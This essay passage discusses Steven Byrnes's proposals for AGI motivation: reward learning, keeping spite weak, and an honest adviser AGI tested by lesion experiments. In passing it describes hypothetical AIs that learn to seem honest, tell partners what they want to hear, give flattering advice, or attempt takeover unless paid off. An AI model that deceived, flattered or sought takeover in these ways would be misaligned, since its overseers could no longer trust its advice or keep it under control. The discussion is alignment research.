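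Byrnes had linked kindness with pausing the process that fits an agent's desires to its reward, but in the July essay he also gives up that hope. He now thinks that pausing by itself produces phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on rewarding the right thing, such as the belief that others are happy. He still sees a dilemma about when to stop updating. An agent that keeps learning from its reward may find situations where the reward no longer matches what its designers wanted. If it stops learning from its reward, its old reactions may lose their meaning as its understanding changes.

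Byrnes also thinks an agent that never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, because the circuit uses the agent's own feelings to interpret other people's. He suggests keeping spite very weak or allowing it only during training, rather than leaving it out. A lesion experiment could test this by removing spite before or after training and checking whether the agent still recognises a spiteful partner.

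Byrnes's preferred AGI is a blunt, truth-seeking adviser that works out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and discusses the options with people. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Byrnes hopes such an adviser could come to take pride in honesty because it dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things. If it learned honesty mainly from the approval of people it admired, he expects it would more easily learn to seem honest. On this account, honesty could depend on an aversion to confusion, which lies outside the compassion / spite circuit. The experimenter could remove this aversion and see whether the agent starts telling partners what they want to hear. Byrnes says his plan still lacks test protocols for its assumptions, and this experiment could be one.

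One reader of the July essay proposed relying on a different motive, by building AIs so averse to risk that they would accept a small, certain payment instead of attempting a takeover. These AIs would be strategic cooperators by design. Byrnes replied that an AI willing to risk a later catastrophe for a payment now might also give flattering advice to secure that payment.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has an opportunity to go rogue. A designer who accepted this could put less weight on comparisons with brains and patients. They would still have to test the motives at each level of ability, because a more capable agent can find opportunities that a weaker one would miss.
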